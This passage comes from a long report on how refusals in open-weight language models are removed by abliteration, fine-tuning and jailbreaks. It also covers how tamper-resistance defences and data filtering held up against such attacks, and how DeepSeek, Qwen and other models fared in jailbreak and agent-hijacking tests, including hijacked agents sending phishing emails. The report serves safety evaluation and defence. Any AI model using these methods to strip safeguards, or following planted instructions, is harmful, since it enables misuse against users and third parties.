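Before refusals are removed, the two models look almost equally safe because they answer so few requests that their knowledge has little effect. After removal, their knowledge has almost its full effect. If removal changes compliance by the same amount in both models, the gap grows in proportion to accuracy.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They concluded that the gap widens with size. Their figures for biology, after abliteration, give these results:

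| Model | Accuracy as released | Compliance as released | Compliance when stripped | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 57% | 2% | 67% | 0.36 |
| Llama 3B | 66% | 3% | 85% | 0.54 |
| Llama 8B | 73% | 0% | 98% | 0.73 |
| Llama 70B (version 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 99% | 0.66 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 92% | 0.10 |
| Qwen 7B | 75% | 43% | 99% | 0.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 81% | 20% | 100% | 0.65 |
| Qwen 72B | 84% | 21% | 98% | 0.65 |

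The team could not abliterate the 405-billion-parameter Llama on its equipment. Fine-tuning the model on 51 harmful examples, however, raised its compliance from 3% to 80% and produced a gap of about 0.65.

The gap generally grew with model size, but the larger models' greater knowledge explains only part of this. Among the smaller Llama models, the gap also grew because abliteration worked more completely on the larger ones. Among the Qwen models, it grew mainly because the small ones had barely refused even before abliteration. The gap shrank from Llama 8B to Llama 70B because the 70B model already answered 18% of the harmful requests as released.

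A small gap can therefore mean that a model knows little, that its safeguards are hard to remove, or that its safeguards were weak to begin with. For someone deciding whether to publish a model, its capability after the safeguards are removed is more useful than the gap. That capability rose with model size in both families, apart from small differences among the largest models.

### What the measure leaves out

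Choosing the right fact from four options is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work or an attack on a computer network. Guessing scores about 25%, so a model that knew nothing but always complied would still have an effective capability of about 0.25. The largest Llama scored 85% on the biology questions in 2025, which also leaves little room on the scale to show improvements in planning or practical troubleshooting.

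Multiplying the two rates assumes they are independent, meaning that a model is as likely to be able to answer correctly when it complies as when it refuses. Suppose a model can answer 80% of requests correctly and complies with 20%. The product is 16%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0%, if the model complies only with requests it can't answer correctly, to 20%, if it complies only with those it can. The assumption matters less for a stripped copy that complies with nearly everything, because it will answer nearly all the requests it can answer correctly.

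In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) partially test whether a model's knowledge is separate from its tendency to refuse. They gave two models of about 8 billion weights WMDP questions, first with the four answer options and then without them. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions they usually refused in open form. They also scored about as well on the questions they tended to refuse as on the others. This supports treating knowledge and refusal as separate, at least for these two models and this kind of question. It also means that a multiple-choice score doesn't measure whether a model's refusals work.

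A larger uncertainty is whether a model with its refusals removed answers dangerous requests as competently as quiz questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their product would be too high if it does not. Young cites an experiment in which editing a model raised its unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

Compliance is also hard to measure. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares two automatic judges, one for compliance and one for harmfulness, and finds that models comply more often than they produce harmful text. A model can comply with a dangerous request by giving a vague, harmless answer. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the two scores often moved in opposite directions during fine-tuning. Simpler methods search replies for phrases such as "I cannot". Young found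 that these counts differed from an automatic judge's by an average of seven percentage points per edited model, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

### Whether removal damages other abilities

If removing a model's refusals also made it less competent, the damage would be a partial safeguard. Jailbreaks can cause such damage, and *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) uses the term "jailbreak tax" for the share of a model's normal performance that is lost when a jailbreak gets past its refusals. The tax appears to shrink as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. Losses were larger on tasks that require reasoning.

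Fine-tuning also does some damage. Dombrowski and colleagues put harmless trivia questions to models stripped of their refusals and had another model grade the answers. After training on harmful examples, the smallest Llama's score fell from 80% to 58%. Here too the more capable model lost less, with the largest Llama falling only from 97% to 92%. Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed in either, so that measure alone would not have shown the loss.

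Abliteration usually does less damage to a model's other abilities. In the same trivia test, the abliterated Llama models scored within two points of the originals. Arditi and colleagues had found similarly small changes in general knowledge, science and arithmetic, of no more than 1.5 points for the largest model in each family. The exception was a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where scores fell by 1 to 3.5 points. Its questions deal with conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports that suppressing the refusal direction in six newer models changed their general-knowledge scores by at most about two points.

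Abliteration seems more likely to damage arithmetic than general knowledge. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared several ways of abliterating small models and found that changes in scores on school mathematics problems ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8. A small disturbance can matter more in a problem with several steps, because one mistake makes the final answer wrong.

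The 2026 comparison found the same unevenness in larger models. One edit lowered Gemma-4-31B's average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and programming by 21.4 points. But Young also tested models that other people had already modified to remove refusals and published. One of these, a modified copy of Qwen3.8-27B, refused 1.4% of the harmful requests, compared with 89.9% for the original, and its average score was within one point of the original's.

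## 2024 to 2026: Attempts to build safeguards that survive release

Removing a model's refusals can cost a few dollars and leave its other abilities almost intact, so a developer who publishes weights can't count on refusals to prevent misuse. From 2024 onwards, researchers tried two ways of building a safeguard that lasts. Some trained models to resist an attacker's later fine-tuning. Others kept hazardous knowledge out of the model, so that a copy without refusals would have little dangerous information to reveal. Outside testers soon broke the defences that relied on special training. Filtering the training data has held up much better, although it covers only some dangers and most of the evidence comes from small models.

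### Suppressing what a model has learned

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove one body of knowledge from a finished model and keep the rest. The developer needs two collections of text, one on the hazardous subject and one on things the model should still know. A common method pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random values, so that the rest of the network can't use them to produce an answer, and penalises any change to its activations on ordinary text.

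The results look good until someone fine-tunes the model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied one such method to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on the biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related background knowledge. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned the model in 26 different ways, and its accuracy rose to an average of 64.9%. With three other methods, accuracy after fine-tuning ended up between 61% and 66%.

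Such a recovery suggests that most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights and that unlearning had only blocked the model from using it. Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern across the research, with even the best unlearning methods failing within dozens of steps (single updates to the weights) of hostile fine-tuning.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Unlike in ordinary unlearning, the developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts it so that the same attack would achieve less.

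TAR is designed to resist an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them for around 500 steps, but who can't afford a large share of what it cost to train the model. Someone with that much money could train a model without safeguards anyway. TAR is not designed to stop jailbreaks.

To restrict knowledge, TAR starts from a model that has already gone through unlearning. It then repeats these steps 750 times:

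1. Take the current weights and fine-tune them on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. Measure how well the attacked version predicts hazardous text.
3. Work out which change to the weights would make the attacked version worse at this, and apply that change to the weights from before the attack.
4. In the same update, correct for any loss of performance on ordinary text.

In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that make this total as small as possible:

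λ₁ · E[ L₁(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L₂(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after the simulated attacker has fine-tuned them, and E is the average over several kinds of attack. L₁ and L₂ are losses, or scores that training minimizes. L₁ is high when the attacked model predicts hazardous text confidently, and L₂ is high when the model has lost ordinary ability. The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each loss counts. In the biology experiments λ₁ was 4 and λ₂ was 1, so lowering L₁ counted four times as much as lowering L₂ by the same amount.

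TAR lowers a loss measured on attack(θ), the weights an attacker would end up with, whereas ordinary unlearning lowers a loss measured on θ itself, which makes the model safe as released.

L₂ has two parts:

L₂(θ) = prediction error on ordinary text + ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖²

The symbol h stands for the model's activations on that text, and θ₀ for the weights at the start of TAR training. The second part is the squared distance between the old and new activations, so it penalises the model for processing ordinary text differently from how it did before TAR training.

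The choice of L₁ mattered a great deal. Earlier work tried to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the model learned to produce a very large error in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered. They replaced this loss with one that rewards the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over the possible next words. With the new loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every step.

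The method also depends on an approximation. Calculating exactly how a small change in θ alters each of the attacker's 64 steps would take a great deal of computation. TAR instead treats the whole attack as a fixed shift in the weights, and assumes that a change that would weaken the attacked version will have the same effect when applied before the attack.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP and on a broad test of general knowledge with related subjects left out.

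| Subject | WMDP, original model | WMDP, with TAR | WMDP, with TAR after attacks | General knowledge, before and after TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

Attacks that restored most of the biology knowledge in other models left the TAR model much closer to guessing. But the TAR model lost an average of 10.6 points of general knowledge, and it resisted some unfamiliar kinds of fine-tuning less well. A version of TAR meant to protect refusals was much less effective. After fine-tuning, attacks on it succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary safety training.

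### What outside testers found

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) checked this claim and a similar one for RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

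Both defences often failed when Qi and colleagues repeated the published attacks or varied them slightly. The TAR paper had reported that two particular attacks left biology accuracy at the level of guessing and that a third raised it to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the most successful run of each reached more than 60%. The published figures were real outcomes, since they fell within the range of these results. But an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so a defence has to hold in every run. A later version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

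The tests also showed that question format can affect measurements of what a model has forgotten. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in their standard format but more than 45% when the testers presented them as an ordinary chat, which showed that it still had much of the knowledge. TAR's developers had meanwhile discovered that biology texts had been mistakenly included in the material the model was supposed to retain, and they released a corrected version.

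The corrected model no longer had this weakness, but it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Compared with the original Llama, its score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test. It also complied with more harmful requests on other subjects. On one test its compliance rate rose from 22.2% to 32.2%, perhaps because the new training had weakened the effects of Meta's training. Most of this damage did not show up on the general-knowledge test used in the original study, where the score had fallen by only about 11 points.

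Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, as the makers of safes do. One common rating means that a safe withstood an expert using ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover other tools or longer attempts.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, testing 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. The models had 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings, then kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test. Without that limit, some attacks produced models that complied with everything but could do very little. One attack cut Qwen3-8B's general score from 59% to 18%.

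An automatic judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its most effective attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but before any attack the TAR model scored about 18% on the general test, against 45% for the undefended one. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The researchers also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. A preliminary test on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights suggested that larger models are no harder to tamper with.

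Several of these defences could still help a company that carelessly includes harmful examples in the data it uses to customise a model. When Hossain and colleagues used a much milder attack, in which only a small part of the training data was harmful, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, all the tuned defences left scores of 0.82 or more.

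These defences are mostly designed to resist fine-tuning, which is only one way to attack a model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that simple attacks without fine-tuning raised success rates against protected models from under 10% to between 16% and 96%.

According to Casper and colleagues, the best tamper resistance that outside testers have confirmed lasts several hundred steps, although developers of defences often report thousands or tens of thousands. They also note that defences that survive longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did.

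### Keeping the knowledge out

Filtering the training data leaves the model with no hazardous knowledge to suppress later. However, a developer may not discover a mistake in the filter until after an expensive training run, and may then have to start again.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of how well filtering training data resists tampering. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI (which had published GPT-J) and AISI. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design, but some learned from filtered data.

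The full filter had two stages:

1. A word list picked out documents that might concern hazardous biology. Another language model had compiled the list from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document with fewer than two of the listed terms passed without further checks, and more than 90% did.
2. A small classifier judged the remaining documents by their content. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 examples, so that it could tell a paper on a dangerous virus from a biology textbook that happened to use some of the same words.

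The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model, but the researchers often left it out, even though this meant removing harmless documents too. For the main part of training, they removed every document the word list caught, which was 8.4% of the total. The last 50 billion tokens came from a mixture with more specialised and instructional text. For that stage, one version again excluded everything the list caught, while another used the classifier to readmit harmless documents, which reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

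A model can get 46% on WMDP's biology questions just by choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version of the test in which the model rates each possible answer separately, so that it can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still showed substantial resistance, even though this was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after training had withstood. After harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles, models protected by a leading post-training defence quickly regained their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores didn't change.

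Filtering did not measurably reduce general ability. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. However, none of the models was very capable. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions, and they did not train any of the models to hold a conversation. The tests also used multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge and did not cover laboratory planning.

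Filtering probably lasted when unlearning didn't because fine-tuning can quickly restore access to knowledge already in the weights, but has to teach a filtered model the subject from the beginning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences currently available, but advises against relying on it alone.

Developers of specialised biology models had already adopted the approach. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of Evo 2, a DNA model whose training data excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and ESM3-open, a protein model whose training data excludes many viral proteins.

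### What a filtered model can still do

Filtered models can still use dangerous information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Someone running a downloaded copy could get the same effect by connecting it to a search tool. Adding a post-training defence helped, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the model.

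O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the document could read it without a model, so the model may add little. But it may add more if it can explain a document the user can't understand. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search more effectively than beginners, and that a model trained on a subject may likewise make better use of what it finds than one that wasn't. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

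Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps is not expensive either. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates its cost at around $200. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect the training text to be harder to obtain. The WMDP questions and accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they are relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. An attacker might need experts to assemble a comparable collection. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether this would be much of an obstacle.

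Newer methods try to make safeguards even harder to remove. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters the data and also periodically interrupts training to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. In tests using medical papers as the unwanted text, a 1-billion-weight model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. That is a large increase, but from a low starting point, and the models are tiny by current standards.

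Another line of work tries to keep more useful text when filtering training data. Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. Some evidence also suggests that filtering works better in larger models. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Rathi and Radford found that it reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion weights. The strongest open models are hundreds of times larger than that.

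Filtering does not work equally well for every kind of harm. When other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, the models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a filter can keep it out. A model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, from almost anything people write. It may also need examples of bad behaviour in its training data to recognise and avoid it.

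### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If every known safeguard can fail, a developer can assume that its own will and test how dangerous the model is without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as it could, then compared it with models that were already available.

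OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then played that role themselves, using the company's own training methods. They first brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. OpenAI did not release these versions.

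The released model's behaviour revealed little about this risk on a biology test of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the worst-case version scored higher than human experts. On a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, however, even the worst-case version scored below the experts.

OpenAI used these results to assess whether an attacker could push the model past the company's "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. It compared the worst-case version with o3, a closed OpenAI model that it had already judged to be below the threshold. The worst-case version was slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation,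 the two performed about equally. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

OpenAI also assessed marginal risk by comparing gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The worst-case version of gpt-oss was generally the best at biology, but often by a small margin. In the SecureBio tests, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a little to the biological help already available but would not substantially advance it.

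OpenAI gave only its own model the additional training. An attacker could have improved the Chinese models too, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. But the test may also have understated what gpt-oss could do in absolute terms, because Wallace and colleagues had limited training data, gave the model fairly simple tools and did not try restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. Like Bengio and colleagues, they warn against judging each release only by comparison with earlier ones.

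The test was also discouraging for OpenAI's own data controls. The company had filtered out hazardous text and roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology questions as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability that was trained without the cut in biology data. Casper and colleagues count this as a failure of filtering and conclude that the results depend on how a developer does it. A model trained on half as many biology papers still learns biology, whereas the Deep Ignorance models were trained on almost nothing about the subject that the filter targeted.

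Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of hostile fine-tuning before release.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Hazardous biology is relatively easy to separate from the other knowledge a model needs because it consists largely of specific facts and techniques, most of them in specialist papers. A model trained without those papers can still write emails, translate contracts and fix software. Some useful research suffers, such as work on vaccines, but most users would not notice the difference.

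Hacking uses skills that developers want their models to have. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read code, work out what it does and test how it handles unexpected input. Programmers do the same to find bugs, and security staff do it to protect their own systems. A filter could remove manuals for known attacks from the training data, but removing everything that teaches these skills would ruin the model as a programming assistant. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence among the unsolved problems of data filtering.

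OpenAI's worst-case test offers some evidence that general skills matter more than specialist text. Additional training on hacking exercises improved gpt-oss by less than the margin of error. Removing refusals made no difference because the original model hadn't refused any of the tasks. When the model failed, it had usually managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned a promising approach too early. None of the models OpenAI tested could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints.

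These weaknesses affected long tasks of any kind, and developers were already working to fix them for commercial reasons. A model that gets better at managing its time and tools will probably get better at hacking too, even if its developer has removed every hacking manual from the training data.

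## January 2025 to July 2026: Tests of how well DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models refuse

Many new models are built from Chinese ones, so how well the originals refuse harmful requests affects many people who never try to remove a safeguard. Between January 2025 and July 2026, security companies, the US government, an anti-terrorism organisation and DeepSeek tested how well Chinese models refuse. DeepSeek's models usually did badly once testers used jailbreaks. Results for other Chinese developers were more mixed, and some American models did about as badly as DeepSeek's.

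### Fifty prompts for DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before answering. On 31 January, researchers from the US technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test in which R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts it was given (Fortune, 2025).

The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 that covers subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical weapons. For each request, an automated program searched for a jailbreak that would get R1 to answer, and it found one every time. Cisco said the whole assessment cost less than $50. The result doesn't show how often R1 would have answered the same requests without a jailbreak.

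Nor does a run of 50 failures prove that R1 never refuses under such attacks. Suppose that it refuses a share *p* of them. The chance of seeing no refusals in 50 random requests is then:

(1 − p)⁵⁰

If R1 refused 2% of the time, this result would occur in 36% of such tests. If R1 refused 6% of the time, the result would occur in about 4.5% of them. Researchers usually rule out rates that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time, so the true refusal rate could be as high as about 6%.

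The small sample also affects the comparison with other models. Futurism pointed out that Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, had a compliance rate of 96%, or 48 of 50 requests. A difference of two requests is too small to show that R1 was worse. Chance can't explain the gap between R1 and the models that complied least, which were OpenAI's o1 at 26% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 36%, according to Capacity. But readers commenting on Cisco's post objected that another closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had done little better than R1, and one put its figure at 86%.

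Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safety. Its test could not show this because the researchers did not compare versions of R1 trained in different ways. Another reader suggested that DeepSeek might instead have put little work into refusals.

### The US government's comparison

CAISI published a much larger evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Most of the 19 benchmarks measured ability, but some measured safeguards.

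According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

Some press accounts give different numbers. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. NIST's 94% is outside the first range, so if the ranges are correct, they must describe something other than the headline comparison. The official figures are safer to use.

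The most useful comparison here would be with gpt-oss, the only open-weight model among the four American ones, but NIST's summary gives only a combined figure of 8% for the American models. If that figure is a simple average that includes gpt-oss, then gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, far below DeepSeek's 94%. It would have reached 32% only if the other three models refused every request.

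CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that a model handles for a user. Hijacking endangers the user, unlike a failure to refuse, which mainly endangers other people. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' login details.

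The evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to assess Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss for that reason. But all four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models have also done relatively well in several other tests. CAISI did not include Llama, which had nearly matched R1's failure rate in Cisco's test, or any model from Google or xAI. The result is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek trailed OpenAI and Anthropic, but much weaker evidence about American models in general.

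### What DeepSeek published about its own models

DeepSeek released its own safety tests in September 2025, alongside a paper on R1 in *Nature*. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) called this a significant shift towards transparency, since Chinese companies had usually said less about safety than American ones. It also reported that DeepSeek's models did slightly better than o1 and GPT-4o on standard safety tests.

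That ranking depends on a filter that people who download R1 do not receive. DeepSeek's service checks each user's message against a list of keywords and passes suspicious conversations to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. With this filter, R1 averaged 95.0% on six public safety tests, compared with 93.6% for o1 and 92.2% for GPT-4o. Without it, R1 averaged 85.9%.

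The difference was largest on HarmBench, where R1 scored 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it. DeepSeek attributed R1's poor result partly to its writing out copyrighted song lyrics on request. Cisco also took its 50 requests from HarmBench, so some of the failures in its test may likewise have been less serious than giving instructions for making a weapon.

DeepSeek also wrote its own test, with 20 questions on each of 28 subjects, from violence and cybercrime to discrimination and family ethics. Staff wrote the questions in Chinese and translated them into English, making 1,120 in total. GPT-4o labelled each reply as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels matched human labels for more than 95% of a sample. DeepSeek then repeated the test, adding jailbreaks chosen at random from a collection of 2,232. The table shows the share of unsafe replies.

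| Model | Plain questions | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

R1 looked safer under attack with the filter, which recognised and blocked most of the jailbreaks. The filter also raised R1's refusal rate on plain questions from 5.6% to 27.3%. DeepSeek advised other companies that host R1 to build a similar filter.

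DeepSeek made R1 and V3 from the same base model, so the large difference between them under attack must come from post-training. That fits Cisco's suspicion that the way DeepSeek taught R1 to reason had weakened its safeguards, but it doesn't show which step was responsible. Reasoning alone can't explain the weakness, since o1 is also a reasoning model and had the lowest rate of unsafe replies among the models tested without DeepSeek's filter, though DeepSeek suspected that OpenAI was running its own strict filter around o1.

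Without its filter, R1 had no obvious weakness in rarer languages. DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages and gave a safe answer five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none. R1 earned 74.2% of the available points, about the same as GPT-4o's 75.2%, and scored at least 60% in every language. DeepSeek had an interest in the outcome because it was grading its own models, but it also published the unflattering 85.9%.

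Later DeepSeek models got better at refusing direct harmful requests. In *Security Stress Test*, a study for FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request they made directly but complied with 98% to 100% when they used jailbreaks. CAISI evaluated the same model in April 2026 and published results on its ability and cost, but none on its safeguards.

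### Qwen: many downloads, few tests

Qwen is the most downloaded family of open models, yet testers have published much less about its refusals than about DeepSeek's. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the technical reports for eight open-weight models and found that those from DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba, which develops Qwen, did not address safety or security.

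Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate family of open filter models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, that check prompts and replies in up to 119 languages. The filters label text as safe, unsafe or "controversial", which lets each business decide how strictly to treat borderline cases. The Qwen team trained the main version on more than 1.19 million examples covering subjects such as violence, hacking, self-harm and politically sensitive misinformation. Qwen's safety-trained models seldom produced unsafe text, so the team had a base model write many of the unsafe examples.

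On seven sets of English prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard filter averaged 90.0 out of 100 on a measure that rewards catching harmful prompts and penalises false alarms. The best competing filter averaged 87.0. The comparison favours Qwen3Guard because, for each set, the team counted the higher score from its two settings, strict and loose. On one set, the same filter scored 82.8 with the loose setting and 68.9 with the strict one. A business using it would have to choose a setting without knowing which suited its users' prompts.

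Qwen3Guard is a system-level safeguard, so its scores don't show how often Qwen itself refuses.

Chang and colleagues at Cisco provide the most direct evidence on that question. They sent each of the eight models 1,024 separate harmful prompts, with no follow-up. They also used GPT-3.5 Turbo to pursue 96 harmful aims in 499 conversations of about five to ten turns, adapting its requests to the answers it got. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

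| Model | Developer's country | Single prompt | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | France | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | China | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | China | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | US | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu AI) | China | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | US | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | US | 15.3% | 25.9% |

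Qwen3-32B had the largest gap between the two tests. It resisted single prompts better than Llama or DeepSeek, so a company that ran only the single-prompt test could have thought it fairly safe. The smaller gpt-oss model did much better than Qwen or DeepSeek on both tests, which is consistent with the limit implied by NIST's combined figure.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because GPT-3.5 Turbo both conducted the attacks and judged whether they had succeeded. Cisco warns that the model may have misjudged both successful and failed attacks. Cisco also sells software for protecting AI models, and the study recommends products of that kind.

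Most other evidence on Qwen comes from tests designed for other purposes. In DeepSeek's own comparison, Qwen2.5 72B was close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the FAR.AI and Young studies of refusal removal, larger Qwen models refused most harmful requests before anyone modified them, while smaller ones refused fewer. CAISI included a Qwen model in its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, but only to compare how closely the models' answers followed Chinese government positions.

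These results cover different model versions, sizes and kinds of request, so they can't show whether Qwen's refusals have improved. They suggest that recent Qwen models refuse most plainly stated harmful requests, but that a persistent user can often get past those refusals. No public test of Qwen's safeguards matches CAISI's work on DeepSeek or GLM.

### GLM-5.2 refuses requests but not tasks

Zhipu AI, whose GLM-4.5-Air did comparatively well in Cisco's test, now calls itself Z.ai. It released GLM-5.2, a much more capable model, on 16 June 2026. Three weeks later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave a mixed verdict on the model's safeguards.

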